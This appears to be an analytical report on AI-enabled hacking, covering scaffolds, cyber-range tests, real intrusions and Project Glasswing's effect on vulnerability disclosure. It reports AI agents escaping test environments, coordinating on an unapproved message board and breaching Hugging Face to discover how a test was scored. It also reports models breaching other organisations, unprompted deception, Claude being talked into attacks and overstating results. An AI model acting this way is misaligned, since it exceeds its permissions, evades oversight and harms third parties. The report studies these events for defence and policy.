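AgentFlow is better evidence because it was tested on a real target. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) designed it to improve its own scaffold. After a failed attempt, it uses signals from the target program to identify which part of the scaffold was at fault, then rewrites that part. With Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser, including two critical ones that allowed an escape from the sandbox. Riegler and colleagues report that Google confirmed all ten, and that the search used 192 graphics processors for seven days. So a model that anyone can download can find serious flaws in a well-defended product, but not on a hobbyist's budget. The result doesn't show how much the model and the scaffold each contributed.

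Tests that change only the scaffold can show that more directly. *ChainAgent* (2026) describes a specialised tool that looks for flaws in web applications and works out how an attacker could link them. With the inexpensive model DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it found 136 real flaws, and Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, found 58. Even with the stronger GPT-5.4, Codex did poorly at linking flaws, finding only 13% of those that would lead an attacker to the goal. A good scaffold helped more than a better model here. However, the figures come from the tool's own developers, and its advantage in finding flaws was smaller with another cheap model.

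The benefit of a scaffold depends on the task. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) tested agents on commercial software without its source code. General agents found flaws almost as well as specialised ones but struggled to prove that the flaws were real. With tools for examining a running program, they became competitive at that too. The project found 39 zero-days in Windows components and earned the researchers $203,000 in rewards.

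Niels Provos goes further and credits the scaffold with most of the ability. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), apparently an account of his experiments, describes how his scaffold found new flaws and repeated some of the discoveries reported for frontier models. The scaffold used Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were on public sale, and the open-weight GLM 5.1. Repeating a discovery is easier than making it, because the researcher already knows there is something to find.

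AISI's results show that the model matters too. The institute ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview through the same range with a simple scaffold, and Mythos got six steps further on average. Nearly all the evidence for scaffolds concerns finding flaws or planning how to exploit them, whereas AISI's range tests a whole intrusion. A weaker model in an excellent scaffold might also complete the range, but none of these studies tested this.

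Attackers would need skill to build such a scaffold. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that theirs took months of work and expertise that most people lack. But they argue that governments worry most about hostile states and organised criminals, who can supply both, and that anyone can copy a scaffold once someone publishes it.

They also recognise that the scaffold problem partly supports restricting models. A developer's tests show only the minimum a model can do, because an outsider with a better scaffold may get more out of it. A developer who can't know the upper limit has a reason to be careful about releasing the model.

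### Whether the capability is unprecedented

According to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are among the largest advances in hacking ability it has seen since testing began. No earlier model had completed either of AISI's two cyber ranges, and both models performed far above the trend it had calculated only two months earlier. However, AISI's records go back only to 2023, so the comparison covers a short period.

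Other models soon matched or beat Mythos Preview's results. AISI reported on 13 April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", and on 30 April that GPT-5.5 had finished it too. By September, Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark where Mythos Preview had achieved just over half the goals.

Human experts can already do most of this work. AISI estimates that a person could take over the same simulated network in 20 hours. But a model can now carry out the whole attack with little direction for a few thousand dollars an attempt, and its user can run many attempts at once.

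The test results do not support the word "unprecedented" for attacks on well-defended networks. Astra's attacks show that a hardened browser and operating system can be breached, but a company's defenders can still notice the intruder afterward. None of the ranges described here had people trying to stop the attack.

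## What has happened outside tests

Real intrusions show how models perform when an organisation's staff may be watching. In 2025 and 2026, people used AI models to attack banks, technology companies and government bodies. AI developers' agents also broke into outside systems during tests, though nobody had told them to. For most of these cases, the public evidence comes from whoever held the logs, usually the model's developer or a security firm, and outsiders can check little of it.

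### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent. The company had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, according to Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025). Anthropic's own account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the group GTG-1002 and reports about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

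The operators chose the targets and convinced Claude that it was doing defensive work. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. The operators approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems, and the final choice of data to take. In the "vibe hacking" cases that Anthropic reported a few months earlier, people directed the operations throughout.

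Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this share from the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which arrived several times a second at the peak, but it doesn't define a unit of work. In its example of a single break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was roughly 1% to 14%. Counting requests also leaves out the work people did beforehand to build the scaffold.

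Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most of the group's tools were ordinary open-source security programs, so its main technical contribution was the scaffold that connected them to Claude.

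Michal Wozniak, an independent security analyst, dismissed the episode as exaggerated and called it advanced automation, according to CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*. That description may be fair, but automation is enough to let a few people attack 30 organisations at once. A bigger problem is that Anthropic did not name the victims or disclose what they lost, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the damage was. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams, so the spying may have continued after Anthropic banned the accounts.

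Anthropic concluded that less experienced and poorer groups may now be able to attack on this scale. GTG-1002 is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

### Criminals in 2026

Google reported on 11 May 2026 that criminals had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw and build an exploit for it. The flaw was in a widely used open-source administration tool and let an attacker get past two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Google says it caught the group before mass exploitation began, and there is no known damage (Expert Insights, *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign*, 2026).

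*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Google had high confidence that AI helped to develop the exploit. Google's confidence was about whether the criminals used AI, not how much of the work it did. Google doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini, but did not identify another. Few organisations had access to Mythos Preview at the time, and researchers have found zero-days with public models, so the criminals probably didn't need a restricted one.

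The attacks on South Korean banks that autumn did far more known harm. On 7 October the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that the suspect had used Claude Code and Artex, an open-source tool that automates penetration testing. Artex has no model of its own but can connect to ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that at least nine banks had disclosed attacks or been named in local reports of them since late September. Shinhan Bank lost personal information on about 25,000 customers and Kookmin Bank on 119.

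CrowdStrike had the records of the attacker's sessions with AI coding tools, which makes the use of AI hard to dispute. In one session the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data. In another the attacker asked for a security researcher's résumé and supplied personal details, which led CrowdStrike to a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong. The firm is less sure who the attacker is. It has "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, and a man who answered the phone number in its report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. TRT Haber's *Güney Kore bankalarına yönelik siber saldırılarda yapay zeka ajanı kullanıldı* reported that China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the case and opposed all cyberattacks.

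Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work against hostile groups, told reporters that AI had let one person attack many targets in a very short time. If he is right, the case supports Anthropic's prediction about small groups much better than GTG-1002 did. But one person may not have been behind all nine attacks. The headline of the Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) calls the link only a possibility, though the article's summary says the hacker breached multiple institutions.

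### Britain's rise in November

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* quotes the NCSC's statement that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used tools originally meant for penetration testing. Some of the attacks took services down or let intruders into systems.

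Scaffolds such as Artex look for simple weaknesses, such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Attackers often run them with open models, or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers. The research firm Infrawatch has found 8,105 machines running such tools, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

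On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. The increase had already begun in September and October, so the growth in November must have been steep.

The size of the problem is unclear, because Burnham gave no number. His statement would be true if the NCSC had received ten such reports in the previous six months and eleven in November. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks of every kind in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 of them as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. On 24 November the NCSC published advice on spotting these attacks, and part of the increase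 may come from organisations then reporting activity they would earlier have taken for ordinary automated scanning.

Burnham also told the MPs that AI tools had enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The department had announced disruption to its online services on 27 November. 10 Downing Street's release *We need to draw a line in the sand* says only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI. Speed alone is weak evidence, since hackers have used fast automated tools for decades. The government has not named the attackers or the tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating its assessment as a completed forensic finding.

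The known damage is modest. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that the department took some services offline as a precaution and that regular payments continued. By the end of November, investigators had found no evidence of stolen personal data but were still looking.

### Developers' agents that broke into real systems

The Hugging Face breach began as a test of hacking skill, for which OpenAI gave its agents a set of security problems and turned off its usual safeguards. The agents got out of the test environment and reached the internet, then broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and worked their way to its production database, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. They used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems.

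*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days, which AI agents coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) puts the number of agents at nearly 700. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, though some accounts describe it as a hunt for the test's answers.

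OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. It also states that the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data, but this assurance does not cover the Hugging Face systems that the agents entered.

AI models have also breached organisations other than Hugging Face. In September Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health statistics in June, which The Business Times calls one of the first known cases of an AI agent hacking a government system. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious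 software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced* later reported that four Claude versions had been involved in such breaches.

Days after the two companies' disclosures, the UK's AISI reported misconduct by agents in its own tests. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI said this was the first time it had seen such severe deception aimed at a real person without any prompting. AISI listed five factors that may have contributed, including its practice of testing models with some safeguards turned off.

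Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether OpenAI and Anthropic had staged the incidents to advertise their models. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and disclosed it before OpenAI did, and the Australian government later reported a separate breach. Wijk and colleagues also studied the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, working a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI could redact their report. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked.

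These breaches caused less known harm than the attacks on South Korean banks, but the companies best placed to prevent them failed to do so. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wants real-time oversight of such systems and warned that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough" (UKTN, 2026).

### Whether tests had predicted the Hugging Face breach

The research organisation Epoch AI published *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) the day after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. The article argues that the details were hard to predict, but that earlier tests and expert assessments had shown that leading models could carry out such an attack with their safeguards off.

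Epoch points to five sets of tests in which the best models found flaws in real code or turned flaws into working attacks on realistic systems. In the spring, Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in only some of its attempts. By July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could do so consistently. In a test by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol found several zero-days in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. For many of these results, the models combined several exploits to gain more and more access, as the agents did at Hugging Face.

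*Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a follow-up to Epoch's article by the same author, argues that the breach did not require a jump beyond the abilities already known from Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a reasonable inference, but nobody has tested it. OpenAI later attributed most of the activity to its prototype, so it is uncertain whether Sol could have done the same alone.

There was also little time to prepare after the tests. Mythos and Sol are far above the earlier trend on Epoch's index of hacking ability, so a forecast based on 2025 models would have been too low. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and the breach followed three months later.

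Epoch's argument is about what the models could do, and Epoch considers their decision to attack a real company a separate and very important matter. There had been a warning of that too, when AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible problem and the model tried to get into the system running the test, setting off a security alert. That one incident made a breach conceivable but wasn't enough to estimate how likely one was.

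### Which attacks needed a top model

The cases differ in whether they involved a restricted or unreleased model and whether the attack relied on a previously unknown flaw.

| Case | Model | Restricted or unreleased model? | Previously unknown flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude, in Claude Code | No | None reported |
| Google's zero-day case | Not identified | Unknown | Yes |
| South Korean banks | Claude and others | None reported | None reported |
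| Rise in UK attacks | Often open models or resold access | None reported | No |
| UK pensions department | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | At least three |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Yes | None reported |
| Australian health portal | An OpenAI agent | Unknown | Unknown |

No malicious attack in the table is known to have involved a restricted model. The GTG-1002 campaign took place half a year before Mythos Preview appeared. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same month as the campaign, had a time horizon of only 16 minutes in AISI's tests. The group could still run a long campaign on Claude because a scaffold divided up the work and people checked the results between stages. This supports the view of Provos and others that attackers can get a lot from an ordinary model in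 a good scaffold.

IBTimes UK reports that, in the NCSC's view, the AI tools used by attackers in Britain gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked, only more speed and persistence at low cost. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, expects a possibly unprecedented rise in incidents but denies that AI has "invented new ways to attack us". According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, he blames vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for far too long. Keeping Mythos from the public does not stop attackers from logging in with default passwords.

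The Hugging Face incident is the case in which using a top model most clearly mattered, since the agents had to find and combine several unknown flaws. But limiting release would not have prevented it, because OpenAI had never made the prototype available outside the company. Better isolation of tests and closer internal monitoring might have prevented it.

The record probably understates attacks with open-weight models. RUSI found that most documented misuse had involved closed models, but those are also the models whose developers can see misuse. Anthropic discovered the group GTG-1002 only because it used Claude. The NCSC has since linked open models to the attacks in Britain and observed Russian hackers retraining such models for their own intelligence needs.

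### Why the absence of a catastrophe proves little

None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone or stopped a vital service for long. Epoch suggests that limits on access are likely why the most capable models have so far mainly helped cybersecurity. The lack of known malicious attacks with restricted models fits that explanation, but it fits others equally well. Criminals may earn enough with cheap tools and simple weaknesses, and spies who succeed try to leave no trace.

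Less than eight months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the end of November 2026. If AI caused one catastrophic attack a year on average, the chance of seeing none in eight months would still be about 51%. The average would have to be above four a year for that chance to fall below 5%. This calculation assumes a constant risk, which probably makes the absence of a catastrophic attack look more reassuring than it is, because both the models and the number of reported attacks grew during those months.

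The Hugging Face breach is also a reason not to infer limited ability from the limited damage. The agents reached a company's production database while trying to work out how a test was scored. Someone using the same prototype to destroy data or demand a ransom would have started with the same access.

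## Whether early access helps defenders

If Project Glasswing's head start works, the partners should find and fix more serious flaws than they would have otherwise, and attackers should have fewer left to exploit. In a November 2026 working paper, Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, tested both predictions on public records of about 177,000 vulnerabilities.

### Comparing firms with and without access

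Companies outside Glasswing also disclosed more flaws in 2026, so Mosk compared the change in disclosures after the launch at 13 firms with access to the change at firms without it. The 13 are the eleven partners named at the launch, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May.

His main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from its models since September 2025, so none could join Glasswing. It bars Russian firms too, but few of them publish their flaws in the CVE catalogue. Including nine Russian firms added only ten flaws and did not change the result.

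The comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch, and uses this equation:

log(1 + *N*) = *firm* + *month* + *β* × *access*

*N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. *Access* is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The *firm* term accounts for lasting differences between firms, and the *month* term accounts for changes that affected all of them alike. *β* is the extra growth at firms with access after accounting for both. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month and the average Chinese firm disclosed fewer than one, so Mosk uses the logarithm to compare growth rates.

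The method assumes that disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. To check this, Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, and found no effect. The two groups also did not clearly diverge until March 2026, when some partners were already using Mythos Preview.

Chinese and American firms disclose flaws under different rules. China requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. The rules date from 2021, so they can't explain a change in 2026 unless officials began to apply them more strictly. Mosk found no sign of stricter enforcement. Disclosures of Chinese flaws rose from about 157 a month to 193 after the launch, though he can't rule out that the authorities withheld others.

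He also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese companies, including Oracle, Intel and several American banks. These companies are more similar to the Glasswing firms, but some may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June, so he ended this comparison at the end of May.

### The rise in disclosures

Mosk's estimate of *β* is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that can do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures also roughly doubled for flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, so the increase was not limited to easy finds.

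The 13 firms did not simply release old reports either, since the median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Microsoft and Google account for about two thirds of the flaws that the firms disclosed after the launch, but the result holds when Mosk leaves out either one.

The choice of comparison group matters more. The estimated increase is only about 40% when measured against the 26 large non-Chinese firms, and the evidence for it is weaker. Part of the difference probably comes from the shorter period, because disclosures grew most after May. But the Chinese firms also lacked every other Anthropic model, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change starting in February, the increase he attributed to Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to 63%. That correction may go too far, because it also removes the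 effect of the partners' early use of Mythos in March.

According to the records of who found each flaw, the firms' own teams found about 4 flaws per firm each month before the launch and 32 after it. This eightfold rise is the best evidence of the model's effect. But the number found by outsiders also rose, from 18 to 54, so outsiders found more of the additional flaws than the internal teams did. Some of these outsiders may have had Mythos, such as Anthropic's researchers or one partner examining another's code, but independent researchers did not. Public AI tools may therefore explain part of the rise, even at firms that had the restricted model.

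Oracle's figures support the same conclusion. The company is not one of the 13 firms, yet its disclosures rose from about 28 per month before the launch to 67 in April and May, and to more than 700 per month from June to September. Oracle may have joined Glasswing in the June expansion or used other models.

Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 notable organisations, including many of Glasswing's partners. The total was about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, roughly five times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Epoch notes that greater interest in looking for flaws may explain part of the increase. Because the count has no comparison group, it can't show how much of the increase Mythos caused.

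Partners may also have found so many flaws because they had free credits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Several AI scanners had already checked curl, a widely used program for transferring data, before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, by contrast, found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. According to Anthropic, that was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

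Epoch concludes that Mythos was clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. If spending accounts for much of the rise, a developer could give defenders much of the same benefit by paying for scans that use a public model.

### Whether attackers exploited fewer flaws

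Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. This drop does not by itself show that Glasswing prevented two thirds of the attacks.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any attack being prevented, simply because firms disclose more flaws. Suppose the firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. If the firms then disclose 3,000 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.47%. That drop of 0.93 percentage points is about the size of Mosk's estimate. The firms' average disclosures rose about fourfold after the launch, though this figure isn't adjusted for changes at other companies. The extra disclosures could therefore explain the whole drop.

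Mosk reaches the same conclusion and calls the effect dilution. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. He found no significant change in the number exploited relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms.

His results on zero-days have the same problem. He counts a flaw as a zero-day if the first public evidence of an attack dates from the day of publication or earlier. The share of such flaws fell by about 0.85 percentage points, from 1.2%. But many zero-days are discovered because somebody notices an attack, whereas a model that scans code mostly finds flaws that nobody is using. Adding thousands of flaws found by scanning lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically. If the partners were finding flaws that attackers would soon have used, the number of zero-days should fall as well, and so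 far it has not.

It may be too early to see such a fall. Before the launch, attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month. The estimates are also imprecise. For flaws exploited within three months, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%, so Glasswing may have prevented many attacks or none, and attacks may even have risen somewhat after it.

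The comparison with Chinese products is particularly weak. Investigators detect attacks on them a median of 175 days after the flaw is published, whereas the median for Glasswing firms' products is the day of publication. For the period studied, Mosk has only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploited within three months, compared with 59 in the Glasswing firms' products. He describes the fall in the exploited share as suggestive, not established.

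He found no surge in attacks, which is better news for the partners. Attackers learn about a flaw when it is published, and the number of Glasswing flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms. But a scoring system that predicts exploitation rated the new flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones. Attackers may have lacked the time or staff to use more of them, and those limits would matter less if a capable model could do the work.

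### The patching bottleneck

Mosk checked whether repairs kept up with discoveries by measuring repair times in reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers. Glasswing firms took no longer to fix these flaws than before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Suppliers of Linux distributions also shipped fixes about as fast as before, taking a median of one day.

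These figures cover only flaws that have become public. The estimated increase at the 13 firms is about 470 extra disclosures a month, but Anthropic reported on 22 May that its partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most were still secret. Mosk acknowledges that there may be a shortage of capacity to repair the secret flaws, which his data don't cover. He also has no data on whether users installed the patches.

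Anthropic's scans of open-source software show the shortage more clearly. Its models produce candidate flaws, and six outside security firms reproduce them, judge their severity and write reports for the software's maintainers. Some candidates go to maintainers without that check. The table compares November figures from Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) with figures for 22 May, which come from Anthropic's announcement that day and from the dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026), a security project.

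| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from about 6% to 12%. But the number still waiting for a patch tripled, because new reports far outnumbered new patches. At least 28,000 more candidate flaws had reached neither the outside firms nor a maintainer.

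Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its pace. Skipping it would shift the work to maintainers, who already receive many poor AI-generated reports. By May, some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so they had time to write patches. Anthropic has since launched a scanner that sends findings to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the curl project received 34 such findings, judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

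These results are hard to compare with Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for the share of reviewed findings that are real, though they look much worse. The outside firms count a bug as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no security reason to fix it, and new flaws are harder to find in curl than in most software. The 94.2% also doesn't cover findings that were sent out without a review.

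Outsiders have raised other doubts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was "a big problem". Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes by November, and Poireault (2026) based the headline *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* on that count. Garrity's figure covers entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard's 629 includes all the patches Anthropic knows of.

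The ledger seems to lag behind the actual fixes. Garrity found only 15 new fixes in it between 8 September and 2 November, while the dashboard total rose by about 200 from the 421 in VulnCheck's September audit to the November figure. By either count, most of the reported flaws still lack a patch.

Garrity also points to more than 1,600 findings marked as duplicates, and suggests that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) gives a different explanation: many reported findings duplicated Anthropic's own. But his concern about delay is sound, because in September VulnCheck identified 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other people can find these flaws independently, attackers may be able to as well.

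Secrecy also protects unrepaired flaws less than it used to. Software makers usually have 90 days to prepare a fix before the finder publishes the details. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit before that period ends. He therefore wants projects to release patches faster, which is hard for maintainers who are already short of time.

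VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the warnings about Mythos were exaggerated. A successful defensive programme would also produce a low rate, since the aim was to find flaws before attackers did. But as with Mosk's percentages, a low rate can't show that anyone prevented an attack, since only about 1% of all the flaws in Mosk's data had known attacks within two or three months of publication.

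### What happened to independent researchers

Large companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws in their products. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, and those who searched the partners' software now had to compete with company teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 outside people and teams credited for at least one flaw published in 2024.

After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than one who had never worked on it, adjusting for their earlier output. These specialists reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese companies. They were as likely as before to report at least one flaw in a given month, so Mosk concludes that they shifted their attention to other companies' code rather than leaving the field.

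The numbers behind the percentages are small. For researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, the decline amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years. Part of the decline may continue a trend that began in 2025, because Mosk selected researchers for being productive in 2024, and they would tend to find fewer flaws later anyway.

Outside researchers' reports to Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had not been credited with finding any flaws in 2024. Established specialists may have lost ground to these newcomers as well as to the companies' own teams. Mosk has no data on bounty payments, so he can't say whether the specialists earned less.

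### Who gains when only some firms have access

When large suppliers such as Microsoft and Google fix flaws in their software, they also protect users in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The firms gain a reputation for safer products and save on bug bounties if their own teams find flaws first.

Companies shut out of Glasswing have to find flaws in their products with weaker tools. Mosk compares Anthropic's rules to an export control, because they give firms in some countries a security advantage over firms in others. The advantage is relative, since disclosures of flaws in Chinese products also rose. But less secure products can also put other countries at risk, because attackers use flaws in Chinese routers and cameras to build large networks of infected devices that can attack computers anywhere.

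Even when a fix exists, a company with better tools may sell it to customers before releasing it to everyone else. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source components through a programme called Lightwell. Customers get patches adapted to the older versions they still run. Everyone else has to wait for the public release, and the companies have not said which components are affected. It is unclear from the announcement whether Mythos found any of these flaws.

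Small open-source projects are the least able to use a head start. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Most receive little money and some receive none. One person maintains most of the code in HarfBuzz, which arranges the letters of scripts such as Arabic on the screen. The original maintainer of libxml2, which many applications and operating systems use to read data files, stepped down in September 2025 after years of work for little pay.

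A more capable model can give an open-source project more repairs to make without adding anyone to make them. Disclosures by the Linux Foundation, the launch partner that supports open-source software, fell from an average of about 16 a month in the half-year before the launch to 9.5 a month from June to September. That count seems to leave out the Linux kernel, so it covers only part of the foundation's work.

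Repairs go much faster when the people who find a flaw own the code. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security had used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, open-source projects had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process.

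Anthropic has begun working with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers process reports. AI can also write patches, and many Glasswing partners now use Mythos to do so. But in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, says that helping a project means creating the fix, testing it, showing how it works and then getting the project to accept it. He considers the last step the tricky one because open source has always depended on trust between people. A maintainer still has to check that a patch from a stranger's model fixes the flaw without breaking anything else.

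## How soon others reach the same capability

Volunteer maintainers need time to check patches, and restricting a model gives them only until someone else offers the same ability without limits. Rival companies can catch up within weeks, as OpenAI did when GPT-5.5 took over the same simulated network as Mythos Preview, but they usually add their own safeguards. The release of an equally capable open-weight model is a firmer deadline, because nobody can monitor its use or withdraw it. Most estimates put the best open-weight models about half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking.

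### The gap in months

Testers measure how far open models trail closed ones by finding an older closed model that scored about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, did this for two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

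Both models did worse in "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was new. AISI puts the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

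AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because the test uses few ranges and a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The method is also coarse. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February, so falling just short of Opus 4.6 can add three months to an open model's estimated lag.

The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though extra attempts help little if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step.

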